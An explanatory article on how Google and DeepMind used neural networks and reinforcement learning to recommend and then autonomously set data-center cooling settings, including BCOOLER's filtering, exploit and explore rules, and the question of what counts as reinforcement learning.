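# Autonomous cooling control in Google's data centers: reinforcement learning on physical plant

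## How a data center is cooled, and the terms needed to follow its control

In 2016, Google and its artificial intelligence laboratory, DeepMind, used neural networks (software that learns patterns from recorded data) to recommend cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centers (Evans and Gao, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, 2016). Two years later, they let the software apply its settings directly while operators supervised (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). The software now sent instructions to the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that Search and Gmail depend on, and a bad instruction could overheat machines.

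### From the server to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. Operators mount servers in racks and arrange the racks in rows, with fronts facing each other across one aisle and backs facing each other across the next. Air enters the servers from the cold aisle in front and leaves into the hot aisle behind, and a barrier usually keeps the hot and cold air from mixing. The air warms by 10°F to more than 40°F (about 6°C to more than 22°C) as it passes through a server, according to the *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), a guide for US federal agencies. The key temperature is at the server's intake, where ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends 18 to 27°C.

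Google has run its halls at the warm end of that range. The whole room served as the cold aisle, at about 27°C, while the hot aisles, enclosed between the racks, reached about 49°C (AIwire, 2012). Google called these enclosures "Hot Huts" and sealed them because cooling works more efficiently when the hot air stays apart from the rest of the floor (Kava, 2012, *Cooling the cloud*).

The heat then passes from air to water. In an air handling unit, a fan blows hot air across a coil of pipes carrying cold water, which cools the air and warms the water. The server floor in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) had many dozens of these units. Each had two controls, the fan speed and the opening of a valve that sets how much water flows. The Hot Huts also used water coils, but these sat at the top of the enclosure and cooled the air as it rose (Miller,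 2012, *How Google Cools Its Armada of Servers*).

Engineers call the cold water in the coils chilled water. It runs in a loop between the server floor and a chiller, which is in effect a very large refrigerator. A compressor drives a refrigerant around a cycle, and the refrigerant absorbs heat from the chilled water at one end and releases it at the other end into a second loop, the condenser water. The loops exchange heat but no water. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulation of such a plant, and once they neglect small losses their energy balance for the chiller is short:

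heat into the condenser water = heat out of the chilled water + compressor power

So the chiller's own electricity also ends up as heat, and the next machine has to get rid of it too.

In a cooling tower, fans move outside air through the warm condenser water, some of the water evaporates, and the rest cools. The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporation alone. A thermometer wrapped in wet cloth measures it when air moves over the cloth. It is well below the ordinary air temperature on a dry day and close to it on a humid one. Real towers don't cool water quite that far, and Van Geet and Sickinger advise designs that come within 5 to 7°F (3 to 4°C) of the wet-bulb temperature.

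In cold weather the plant may be able to leave the chiller's compressors off. If the wet-bulb temperature is low enough, tower water can cool the chilled water directly through a heat exchanger, a device that passes heat between two streams of water without mixing them. This is called free cooling, or a water-side economizer, though the fans and pumps still draw power. On a mild day, a heat exchanger placed upstream of the chillers lets the tower remove part of the heat, which reduces the chillers' load. Van Geet and Sickinger consider the method best suited to climates where the wet-bulb temperature stays below 55°F (13°C) for at least 3,000 hours a year, and they note that many data centers in cool climates have no chillers in use. Google relies on free cooling so heavily that its *Getting the heat out* omits chillers and describes two loops of water, the heat exchangers between them, and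 towers on the roof.

The newest AI hardware mainly changes the beginning of this chain. Nvidia's Rubin generation of servers has no fans and cools every component with liquid as warm as 45°C (Parker, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, 2026), which removes the air step. Coolant that warm can also give up its heat in dry coolers, which blow outside air over closed pipes and evaporate no water. The cooling plant still has water loops, pumps and fans, and in some designs a cooling tower. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes the Frontier supercomputer, where 25 liquid-cooled cabinet units pass their heat to a central hot-water system and then to a cooling tower.

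### Measuring the efficiency of cooling

The industry usually measures a data center's energy efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, normally over a year. A facility that uses 109 kWh for every 100 kWh that reaches its computing equipment has a PUE of 1.09.

Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for the company's large data centers and 1.56 for the industry. PUE cannot be below 1, and the amount above 1 is the PUE overhead, which is the energy used for everything except computing, per unit of computing energy. A PUE of 1.09 means an overhead of 0.09, or 9 kWh for every 100 kWh of computing. S&P Global (2026) reported that Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, so an overhead of 0.09 across all of them would be roughly 3.5 TWh.

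PUE has quirks. The overhead includes electrical losses and lighting as well as cooling. And the small fans inside servers count as computing equipment. Van Geet and Sickinger give the example of a server whose fans speed up by 30 percent when the intake air warms from 77°F to 91°F. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so those fans then draw more than twice the power, and all of the increase lands in the denominator of PUE, where it makes the building look better. (In most cases, they add, the saving in cooling is much larger than this cost.)

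Engineers measure the efficiency of the cooling system alone in kilowatts per ton, which is the electric power the system draws divided by the cooling it delivers. A ton here is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kW. A plant that draws 800 kW to deliver 1,000 tons of cooling runs at 0.8 kW/ton. The guide rates 1.1 as standard, 0.8 as good and 0.6 as better.

### Setpoints and the rules that choose them

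Ordinary cooling plants have two layers of control. The lower layer consists of feedback controllers, each of which holds one quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. For example, if a chiller's setpoint for the water leaving it is 45°F and a sensor reads 46°F, the controller speeds up the compressor until the water returns to 45°F. Most of these controllers are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which base each correction on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. A PID controller holds its setpoint whether or not that setpoint is sensible.

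The upper layer chooses the targets. Engineers write a set of rules, called the sequence of operations, that determines which equipment runs and at what setpoints. For example, the rules may specify how many chillers to start at a given load or how cold the tower water should be. On-site computers, called the local control system, carry out these rules and send the setpoints to the lower layer. Even machines of the same kind need some coordination from above. Lazic and colleagues explain that independent controllers on a server floor may settle into a state where some air handling units do little while others run at full capacity to compensate, so the floor they studied had a supervisory layer to rebalance the units.

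Evans and Gao gave three reasons why good cooling rules are hard to write: the equipment, its operation and its surroundings interact in nonlinear ways; nobody can write a rule for every condition; and each site is different.

The rule of thumb "run as little equipment as possible" saves energy with chillers at light load but not with cooling towers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, plots power against load for one and two chillers at a commercial building, using only data from similar weather. Two chillers used more energy than one at about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. Two cooling towers with their fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed. Because fan power varies with the cube of speed, each fan then draws an eighth of its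 full power, so the pair uses a quarter of the power of the single tower.

The temperature of the tower water is harder to set, because whether to raise or lower it can depend on what else is running. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, examined a Google site where operators had raised the temperature of the water going to the server floor by 3°F, partly by accepting warmer water from the towers. PUE fell by about 0.005 when the towers worked alone, because their fans could slow down. When a chiller is also running, warmer tower water makes its compressor use more power, because it has to push heat into that water. At one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, colder tower water increased the towers' power use but reduced the plant's total. The best balance between tower and chiller varies with load, air temperature, humidity and the number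 of machines running, and the hand-written rules there accounted for this only coarsely.

Operators also can't find the best settings by trying them all. The plant in Luo and colleagues' study had twelve settings, and even with only four candidate values for each continuous one, there were on the order of ten million combinations. Weather and computing load would change long before anyone could test a useful fraction of them.

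Google's published figures show that PUE varies with both weather and site. At its campus in Storey County, Nevada, PUE was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third, so the overhead more than doubled between winter and summer. Facilities can differ even under the same weather. Google lists two in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and over the twelve months to its 2026 report one averaged 1.11 and the other 1.08, so rules tuned for one may not suit the other.

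### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions whose effects may take time to appear. Its terms are easiest to learn from a single chiller plant, so this section uses the one that Luo and colleagues describe.

Time is divided into five-minute steps. At each step, the *state* is a list of 50 readings from the plant's sensors, including temperatures, water flow, and which machines are on. Strictly, a state should contain everything that affects what happens next. Sensor readings never quite do, but researchers use the word anyway. The *action* is a list of twelve settings, including a temperature setpoint between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers and the number of towers and pumps to run. The *reward* is a score for the step, here the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so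 using less energy gives a higher reward. A plant with everything switched off would get the highest possible reward while the building overheated, so the problem also needs limits on temperatures and other readings.

A *policy* is any rule that turns a state into an action. The sequence of operations is already a policy, one that people wrote by hand. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns more reward over time, not just in the next step. The total it tries to maximize, the *return*, is

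r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 they count in full, and the sum then usually stops after a fixed number of steps.

The remaining term is the *action value function*, written Q(s, a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. In an invented example, a plant drawing a steady 400 kW uses 100 kWh over three five-minute steps. If the controller instead sets the towers to produce colder water, their fans speed up at once and the plant draws 412 kW for the first five minutes. The colder water then reaches the chiller, the compressor does less work, and the plant draws 388 kW for the next ten. This action earns a worse first reward than leaving things alone, about −34.3 against −33.3. But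 over all three steps the plant uses 99 kWh, so the action value is −99 against −100, and producing colder water is the better choice.

Once the action values of a policy are known, the policy can be improved by choosing the action with the highest value in every state. The new policy will do at least as well as the old one if the values are correct. On a real plant, the values are estimated from a limited record of past operation, and the estimate may be badly wrong for a combination of setpoints that nobody has ever run.

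## From predicting efficiency to automatic control, 2014 to 2018

Between 2014 and 2018, Google moved from using learned models to predict the efficiency of its cooling plants, to using them to recommend settings, and then to using them to control the plants directly. For prediction, the model estimates the PUE for settings that a person has chosen. For recommendation, the software searches through possible settings and passes the best to an operator, while under automatic control it sends its settings straight to the plant. The same kind of neural network can be used for all three, but its mistakes have different effects. A wrong prediction misleads whoever relies on it, and an operator may catch a wrong recommendation before entering it. Under automatic control, a wrong setting reaches the pumps unless some other check stops it.

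### Predicting PUE

The work began as a side project by Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on Google's data center team, who used the share of working time that Google let employees spend on their own ideas. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, he recalled that an online machine learning course in 2013 had led him to teach himself programming.

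Google released Gao's white paper in May 2014, and it is still the most complete description of any of the models covered here. Gao gave the network 19 inputs. Two measured the computing load, six described the weather, and the other eleven described the cooling plant, including how many pumps, towers and chillers were running and the target temperature of the tower water. He advised against using the cold aisle temperature as an input, because settings further upstream determine it.

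The network had five hidden layers of 50 nodes each. A node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. After the last layer comes a single number, the predicted PUE. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over hundreds or thousands of rounds, to reduce the cost

J(θ) = (1/2m) [ Σ (predicted PUE − actual PUE)² + λ Σ θ² ]

where m is the number of training examples and θ stands for the weights. The second sum penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit noise in the data. Gao set λ, the strength of the penalty, at 0.001.

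His data consisted of 184,435 samples at five-minute intervals, nearly two years of operation. He trained the network on 70 percent of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. On the test data the predictions were off by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

*Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) described this as 99.6 percent accuracy, which is right for a PUE of 1.1. But only the overhead can be reduced, and at that PUE it is 0.1, so the same error is 4 percent of the overhead. Gao also made the test easier by shuffling the samples before dividing them, which he did to avoid training on old data and testing on new. About nine in ten test samples therefore had a neighbor in the training set from five minutes earlier or later, when the weather and the plant would have been almost the same. The test mostly measured how well the network filled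 gaps in the period it was trained on, and predicting the following summer would have been harder. Gao found larger errors at PUEs above 1.14, where he had few examples.

The model was still accurate enough to be useful. An engineer could change one input, hold the other 18 constant and see the predicted PUE without changing the plant itself. The 3°F rise in water temperature at one Google site began as such a simulation. Gao checked the predicted saving by comparing three weeks of warmer operation with a year and a half of cooler operation, using only periods with similar load and weather. The measured saving was close to the prediction when the towers were working alone.

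In another case, Google rerouted about 40 percent of a site's server traffic for several days to keep workers safe during an electrical upgrade. A plant set up for the full load runs inefficiently on a much smaller one. The team used simulations and its knowledge of the site to choose new settings, which lowered PUE by about 0.02 compared with the old ones.

The model also exposed faulty data. Google decided in 2011 to count natural gas in its PUE figures and had to install automated gas meters. Some meters sent one pulse for every 1,000 standard cubic feet of gas and others used different ratios, which caused confusion over units. Local teams noticed the problem because the measured PUE rose 0.02 to 0.1 above the prediction whenever a site burned gas. The prediction was closer to the truth than the measurement, but people had to work out which was wrong. Gao advised analysts and operators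 to use "reasonable discretion" with the model's output.

### Recommending settings

A simulator evaluates only the settings that somebody thinks to try, and a cooling plant has too many combinations of settings to try them all. Gao told Sequoia Capital that in 2016 he watched AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players. Go also has too many combinations to try them all, and Gao emailed Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind to suggest that similar methods might run a data center. Two weeks later Suleyman arrived in California with a team.

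Gao's 2014 model related the plant's settings to PUE at the same moment. Evans and Gao instead trained an ensemble, meaning several networks with the same task, to predict the average PUE in the period ahead. They also trained two ensembles to predict the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject a recommendation that seemed likely to take the plant outside its operating limits. A model that predicts only PUE could give a high rating to a change that saves energy now, even though the change may let the building warm slowly.

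The closest thing to a technical account of this design is a DeepMind patent, Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*. The patent calls one complete combination of settings a "setting slate". In the first claim, which appears in RPX's patent database entry *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, the system starts with the current state of the data center and a set of candidate slates. It runs each slate through models specific to each operating constraint to produce a second set. In a related application, also listed by RPX, every model in an ensemble gives each slate an efficiency score. The system uses these scores to choose the new settings, according to the abstract in Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jim Gao*. The steps fit Evans and Gao's outline, but a patent claim defines what a company wants to protect and doesn't prove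 that Google ran exactly this method.

In the pilot, engineers and operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the settings by hand. Gao remembered sitting with the operators at a site in Iowa, looking at the proposed settings and concluding that the software had learned the wrong thing. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use fell sharply. He said the system kept to the limits the operators already worked under, including temperatures, minimum pump speeds and how quickly a chiller could start and stop.

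Evans and Gao published a graph of a typical day of testing. PUE dropped when the team turned the recommendations on and jumped back up when the team turned them off.

Developers Gamble and Gao later described the 2016 system as one that made recommendations for people to implement, and Gao told Sequoia that the pilot was not autonomous. Some reports at the time gave the software a larger role. In Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), a Bloomberg story, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that it "controls about 120 variables", including fans, cooling systems and windows. He was probably counting the variables that the recommendations covered. TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* concluded from his statement that machine learning now controlled the data center, but noted that Google's post did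 not mention the control system.

### Why the operators wanted automatic control

Gao said operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes for recommended changes, which they then had to enter. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators had learned useful practices from the system but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

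Dan Fuenffinger, one of those operators, gave further reasons in VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018). He said automation allowed smaller and more frequent adjustments, with fewer mistakes. A person who has to type in every change will tend to make few of them, even though the right setting may change within half an hour.

Google first had to find out whether software in the cloud could operate the machinery. It bought its chillers from manufacturers but had programmed some of its own industrial controllers and modified the building management system, the software that runs a building's equipment. Gao recalled standing with a colleague in a 90-megawatt data center, next to a chiller the size of a bus. The colleague submitted a code change from his laptop, and the chiller started up. This showed that a remote command could work the equipment, but Google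 still had to work out how to choose good commands.

### One five-minute cycle

Google's graph of the autonomous system's results starts in September 2017, about a year before the company announced the system. Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

1. The software in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible combinations.
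3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, as well as those that break safety limits set by the operators. From the rest it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. It sends the chosen settings to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own limits.
5. If the settings pass, the local control system puts them into effect. Five minutes later the next snapshot includes their first results.

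The local system can therefore reject an instruction. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao and Gamble, 2022), a related patent application, likewise describes a process that includes deciding whether to adopt the machine learning system's settings.

When Google removed the person from the cycle, it also restricted what the software could do. Gamble and Gao kept it within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range later. Luo and colleagues note that their 2022 controller managed several chillers, unlike the 2018 system. They add that a Google data center's demand for cooling is fairly steady compared with a commercial building's, so the 2018 system had an easier problem in that respect too.

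The software has since begun to use weather forecasts too, Google engineer Peter Pellerzi said in the company's 2025 podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. He described watching it turn down a chiller and slightly speed up the fans and pumps because of the weather expected two hours later. He said that an operator could not predict in this way, and that having to adjust the controls every two minutes would make you "lose your mind".

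### What changed for the operators

Under the 2016 arrangement, settings recommended by email took effect only after a person approved them and typed them in. In 2018, settings that passed the automatic checks took effect unless somebody intervened. Operators now used their judgment to set limits beforehand and monitor the plant afterward.

According to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, an August 2018 article in MIT Technology Review, managers could watch the system work, see its confidence level for each proposed change, and step in. Operators could also return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centers, told the magazine that managers had come to trust the earlier system and had few concerns about giving the new one more control.

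During a tornado watch in the Midwest that summer, the software changed a cooling plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), which carries a short extract of a Data Center Knowledge report, adds that on closer scrutiny the change turned out to be the right one for saving energy in those conditions. The operators in Iowa two years earlier had also doubted what they saw, but they could decide whether to try it, whereas this time the software had already changed the settings before the scrutiny began.

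Google's staff pointed to such surprises as a benefit. In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao named two strategies that engineers had not thought of: reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, where conventional logic called for more, and spreading the cooling over more equipment. The second can't have been entirely new, at least for cooling towers, because Gao's 2014 paper derives it from the physics of fans and shows PUE falling as more towers run. The software may have applied the idea more widely, or at moments when the hand-written rules did not.

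### What Google has not published

Evans and Gao promised in 2016 that an "upcoming publication" would explain how they had built their system, so that other operators could benefit. That account has not appeared. In 2018 the trade magazine Electronics Cooling noted that much of Google's data on the system was still unpublished, and the patents and the 2022 paper on commercial buildings provide only some of the missing information.

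In 2014, Gao listed every input to his first model and the size of every layer. Google has disclosed much less about the systems of 2016 and 2018. It has not given the number or size of the networks in an ensemble, and it has published no list of the sensors the systems read or the settings they chose. The closest thing to such a list is Hassabis's figure of 120 variables. Google also has not explained how the 2018 software dealt with billions of combinations in under five minutes.

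The number of sites is also unknown. Evans and Gao described testing on "a live data centre", while Gao later said that the pilot covered a couple of data centers. In 2018 VentureBeat reported that the software was running the cooling at one data center, but Gamble and Gao wrote "multiple". Gao told Trellis that Google planned to add more. Pellerzi confirmed in 2025 that Google had used machine learning on its cooling plants for several years, but did not say at how many sites.

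Gamble and Gao's graph shows Google's count of training examples growing from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million in ten months. A plant that yields one example every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, so it would need about 760 years to produce 80 million. Google may have pooled data from many sites, sampled more often or counted several examples per snapshot, but the announcement doesn't explain which.

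The most important missing evidence about the system's safety is its operating record. Gamble and Gao wrote that the system was working "safely and dependably", but Google has not released figures on how often the local control system rejected an instruction, how often operators took over, or whether a temperature ever exceeded its limit while the software was in control.

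## How the controller chooses an action, and whether it is reinforcement learning

Google has not published the rule its software uses to choose between combinations of settings. The closest published rule is the one used by BCOOLER, the algorithm that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested at two commercial sites. Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core is similar to the algorithm in Google's data centers, and they describe BCOOLER in enough detail to work through a single decision with numbers. Those numbers come from the commercial sites and may differ in Google's data centers.

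The name stands for "BVE-based COnstrained Optimization Learner with Ensemble Regularization". BVE, or behavior value estimation, estimates the value of actions from a record of how people or programs ran the plant. Ensemble regularization penalizes unfamiliar actions on which several networks disagree.

### What the networks predict

Each network takes in the 50 sensor readings that make up the state and the 12 settings of a proposed action, for a total of 62 numbers. It returns 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 is the highest value that a sensor reading with a limit, such as a water temperature, will reach in the same 15 minutes, or the lowest value if the limit is a minimum.

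The training examples come from the plant's own record. For any past moment, the software takes the state and the settings as input and looks up what happened next. Since the plant works in five-minute steps, the right answer for power is

(P₁ + P₂ + P₃) / 3

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the average power in the three steps that followed. If the plant drew 520, 495 and 485 kW after some action, the network should have predicted 500 kW. If the chilled water peaked at 44.6°F in that quarter of an hour, it should have predicted 44.6°F. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared errors, added up over all 25 outputs. The software first puts the outputs on a common scale, so that a quantity in hundreds of kilowatts doesn't swamp one in fractions of a degree.

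The power prediction is really an action value. The return has γ = 1 and stops after three steps, and using average power instead of total energy doesn't change which action is best. Researchers call this kind of training answer a Monte Carlo target, because it comes entirely from what happened after the action. The main alternative, temporal-difference learning, uses only the first reward from the record and fills in the rest with the network's own estimate:

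r₀ + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy would take there.

Luo and colleagues give four reasons for choosing Monte Carlo targets over temporal-difference targets. Building managers find a fixed period easier to understand than a discount factor. Temporal-difference targets are awkward for predicting the highest or lowest reading in a period. Their main advantage is that they can evaluate a policy other than the one that produced the data, but researchers have found this unreliable when the learner uses stored data. They would also take a lot of computation, because finding a′ means searching about 100,000 possible actions for each example. A month of data holds around 10,000 examples, so one pass through it would need about a billion evaluations.

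BCOOLER uses ten networks of identical design, each with one shared hidden layer and two more for every prediction, all with 128 nodes. The networks start from different random weights and see the training data in different orders. Their predictions are usually similar for actions like those in the training data, because all ten were fitted to the same examples, but tend to differ more for unfamiliar actions. The controller uses the mean of the predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. The standard deviation measures disagreement between the networks, which is only a rough guide to error because networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor can all make the same wrong prediction.

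The software retrains the networks every day on all the data collected so far.

### Searching the combinations

Many reinforcement learning systems train a second network that outputs an action directly. Luo and colleagues thought it would be difficult to build a network whose output satisfied dozens of interacting limits, so BCOOLER searches for an action instead.

The search starts from the present settings. For each continuous setting, the software draws random increases and decreases between the smallest and largest changes allowed, using a logarithmic scale so that small changes outnumber large ones. It then builds combinations one setting at a time, dropping any partial combination that already breaks a limit on the settings themselves. This usually leaves on the order of 100,000 candidates. If there are more, the software keeps a random sample of about that size. Scoring the candidates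 with ten networks takes about a million evaluations, and the controller has to finish within a minute so that it acts on fresh readings.

The 2018 software may also have used a search like this to deal with billions of possible actions. The search covers settings near the current ones fairly well and the rest thinly. If a much better combination is several large changes away, the controller might take many steps to reach it, or might never find it.

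### Filtering, exploiting and exploring

The controller now has 100,000 candidates, each with a predicted power and 24 predicted readings. It first removes those that seem likely to break a limit on a reading. For an upper limit u, a candidate a stays in only if

μ_c(a) + ασ_c(a) ≤ u

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions for that reading, and α sets how much the disagreement counts. The less the networks agree, the further below the limit their average has to be.

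Ninety-five percent of the time the controller then *exploits*, which means that it takes the action that looks best on present knowledge. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

−μ_E(a) − ασ_E(a)

where μ_E and σ_E are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted power. Disagreement makes an action look more expensive.

The other 5 percent of the time it *explores*, trying something in order to learn from the result. Here disagreement counts in an action's favor:

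score(a) = −μ_E(a) + ασ_E(a)

The controller draws one candidate at random, with probabilities that rise with the score:

P(a) = exp(β · score(a)) / Σ exp(β · score)

The sum runs over all remaining candidates, and β sets how strongly the draw favors high scores. Luo and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.01.

Suppose there are only three candidates and one reading has a limit of 45°F. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and the scores are in kilowatts.

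| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus σ (°F) | Exploiting score | Exploring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 44.5 ± 0.3 | 44.8 | −510 | −490 |
| B | 480 ± 50 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | −530 | −430 |
| C | 470 ± 5 | 44.8 ± 0.4 | 45.2 | removed | removed |

C has the lowest predicted power, and the networks' power predictions for it are close together. Its average predicted temperature is within the limit, but adding the standard deviation raises it to 45.2°F, so the filter removes C. Between A and B, the exploiting rule picks A because B's predicted saving of 20 kW is smaller than its extra 40 kW of disagreement. With α = 0, the controller would not have accounted for disagreement and would have chosen C.

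When the controller explores, B's score is 60 kW higher than A's. With β = 0.01, that makes B e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely as A, so the controller picks B about 65 percent of the time. It still excludes C because the filter also applies during exploration. Under both rules together, the controller picks B in about 3 percent of such decisions. Each time, the plant records how much power it actually uses under B, and after retraining, the networks' predictions for B should differ less.

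With thousands of surviving candidates, a β of 0.01 makes exploration close to a uniform random draw. If the scores are in kilowatts, as assumed here, an action must score 230 kW better than another to be ten times as likely to be chosen. Luo and colleagues do not give the units, and if the scores are on the common scale used in training, the draw is almost uniform. The logarithmic search limits the effect on the plant because most candidates keep each continuous setting close to its current value. The controller makes 288 decisions a day and explores in about 14 of them, or once every 100 minutes on average.

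The 2018 system that Gamble and Gao describe discarded low-confidence actions, whereas BCOOLER applies no such cutoff to power predictions. If B's predicted power were 440 kW instead of 480, with the same disagreement of 50 kW, its exploiting score would be −490 and it would beat A. A cutoff that excluded actions as uncertain as B would reject it however large the predicted saving. Gamble and Gao also do not mention exploration, though their announcement was brief and may have left it out. If the 2018 system did not explore, it would have gathered little new evidence about the actions it discarded, so its predictions for them could have stayed uncertain.

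### What counts as reinforcement learning

*The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning* (1992), an introduction in the journal *Machine Learning*, defines the field as learning which action to take in each situation to maximize a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to find out by trying them. In the harder cases, an action also affects the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. The two distinguishing features are therefore trial-and-error search and delayed reward. Three related methods lack one or both of these features, or have them in another way.

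A controller can combine supervised prediction with search without using reinforcement learning. A network learns from recorded examples with known answers, as Gao's did in 2014, and a search program then looks for the input with the best predicted result. The system doesn't learn from the results of its chosen actions unless someone adds those results to the training data.

A contextual bandit learns by trial and error but has no delayed effects to deal with. It observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next situation arrives regardless of what it chose. Choosing an advertisement for each new visitor to a website is roughly such a problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the condition as

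P(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t) = P(x_{t+1} | x_t)

which means that once the present situation x_t is known, the action a_t gives no further information about the next one. The learner still has to explore, but it has nothing to plan.

Model-predictive control handles delayed effects by planning. The controller uses a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and feeds each prediction back into the model to work out where a sequence of actions would lead. The controller then carries out the first action of the sequence it has chosen, observes the result and plans again. The model can come from physics, in which case the controller needs no trial and error.

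Model-predictive control that learns its model from data can also be called reinforcement learning. Rawat calls an algorithm model-based if it plans through an explicit model of how states follow from actions, and model-free if it learns values or a policy directly from experience. Model-predictive control with a learned model is model-based by this definition, and Lazic and colleagues call their server-floor controller both model-predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) classifies the same controller as model-predictive control and treats reinforcement learning as a separate family. Luo and colleagues separate the two on practical grounds, saying that model-predictive control requires engineers to develop and maintain a detailed physics model of each building, while reinforcement learning does not.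 Much model-predictive control does require such a model, but Lazic and colleagues' controller instead learned a simple model from data within hours.

Lazic and colleagues also use the label "model-predictive control" loosely. They list Gao's 2014 white paper among its earlier uses in building cooling. By their own definition, such a controller optimizes a predicted trajectory, but Gao's network predicted only one PUE, for the same moment as its inputs. Labels in this literature are therefore a poor guide to what a system does, and it's better to look at how each system learned and how it chose actions.

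### The 2016, 2018 and 2022 systems

According to its published description, the 2016 system combined supervised prediction with search. Evans and Gao trained its networks on data that sensors had already collected. Its hour-ahead checks on temperature and pressure somewhat resembled model-predictive control, but they tested a single set of recommended actions, and Evans and Gao do not describe planning a sequence of actions.

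The mathematics of training can't determine whether these systems use reinforcement learning. The 2016 networks learned to predict future average PUE, and BCOOLER's learn to predict future average power. Luo and colleagues point out that fitting a network to Monte Carlo targets is a regression problem, which is ordinary supervised learning. One could describe the 2016 networks as an action value function for the operators' policy, and the recommendations as one round of improvement on that policy. The important difference is whether the networks then learn from the results of their own recommendations, and Evans and Gao do not describe such a second round.

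They don't use the term reinforcement learning either. TWIML, citing Bloomberg, reported that Hassabis's presentations suggested a technique like the deep Q-networks DeepMind had trained to play Atari games. Those networks learned from the outcomes of their own play, using temporal-difference targets. TWIML's third-hand report is weak evidence, and nothing in Evans and Gao's first-hand description supports it.

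The evidence for reinforcement learning is better for the 2018 system, though still indirect. Gamble and Gao do not mention reinforcement learning, but they call the software an "agent", the field's usual word for a learner that acts. The same month, Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) stated that the algorithm was based on reinforcement learning, which it explained partly in terms of exploring "uncharted territory". Google's announcement does not mention exploration, so the trade magazine was probably describing the field in general.

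However, the automatic system did choose its own settings, and the sensors recorded how the plant responded. Gamble and Gao attribute its increasing savings to additional data, which implies that they kept retraining it. They also quote Fuenffinger, the operator, who watched it learn to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, reducing the energy needed for cooling. A network trained only on the operators' records might have learned this too, if the records from earlier winters contained examples of it. Still, a system that acts, records the results and trains on them is learning by trial and error, even if it never takes an action just to gain information.

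BCOOLER clearly meets the trial-and-error part of the definition. Luo and colleagues describe it as a form of policy iteration on the real plant. Each day the networks re-estimate the action values from a record that includes the previous day's decisions, and the new estimates produce a new policy. BCOOLER also explores on purpose. Rawat observes that model-free algorithms rarely learn by interacting directly with the real world because engineers normally use a simulator, but Luo and colleagues had no accurate one for their plants.

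The controller only just meets the delayed-reward part of the definition of reinforcement learning. A contextual bandit algorithm with the same networks and choice rules would pick the same actions if its reward were defined as the average power over the next 15 minutes. The plant itself is not a bandit problem, because colder tower water now changes the plant's state in five minutes. The outcome over 15 minutes also depends on the next two actions, which the controller's own policy will choose. An action's value can therefore change when the policy changes, which gives the daily re-estimation a purpose it would not have in a pure bandit. The difference from a bandit is small, though, because only two later decisions affect the outcome being predicted.

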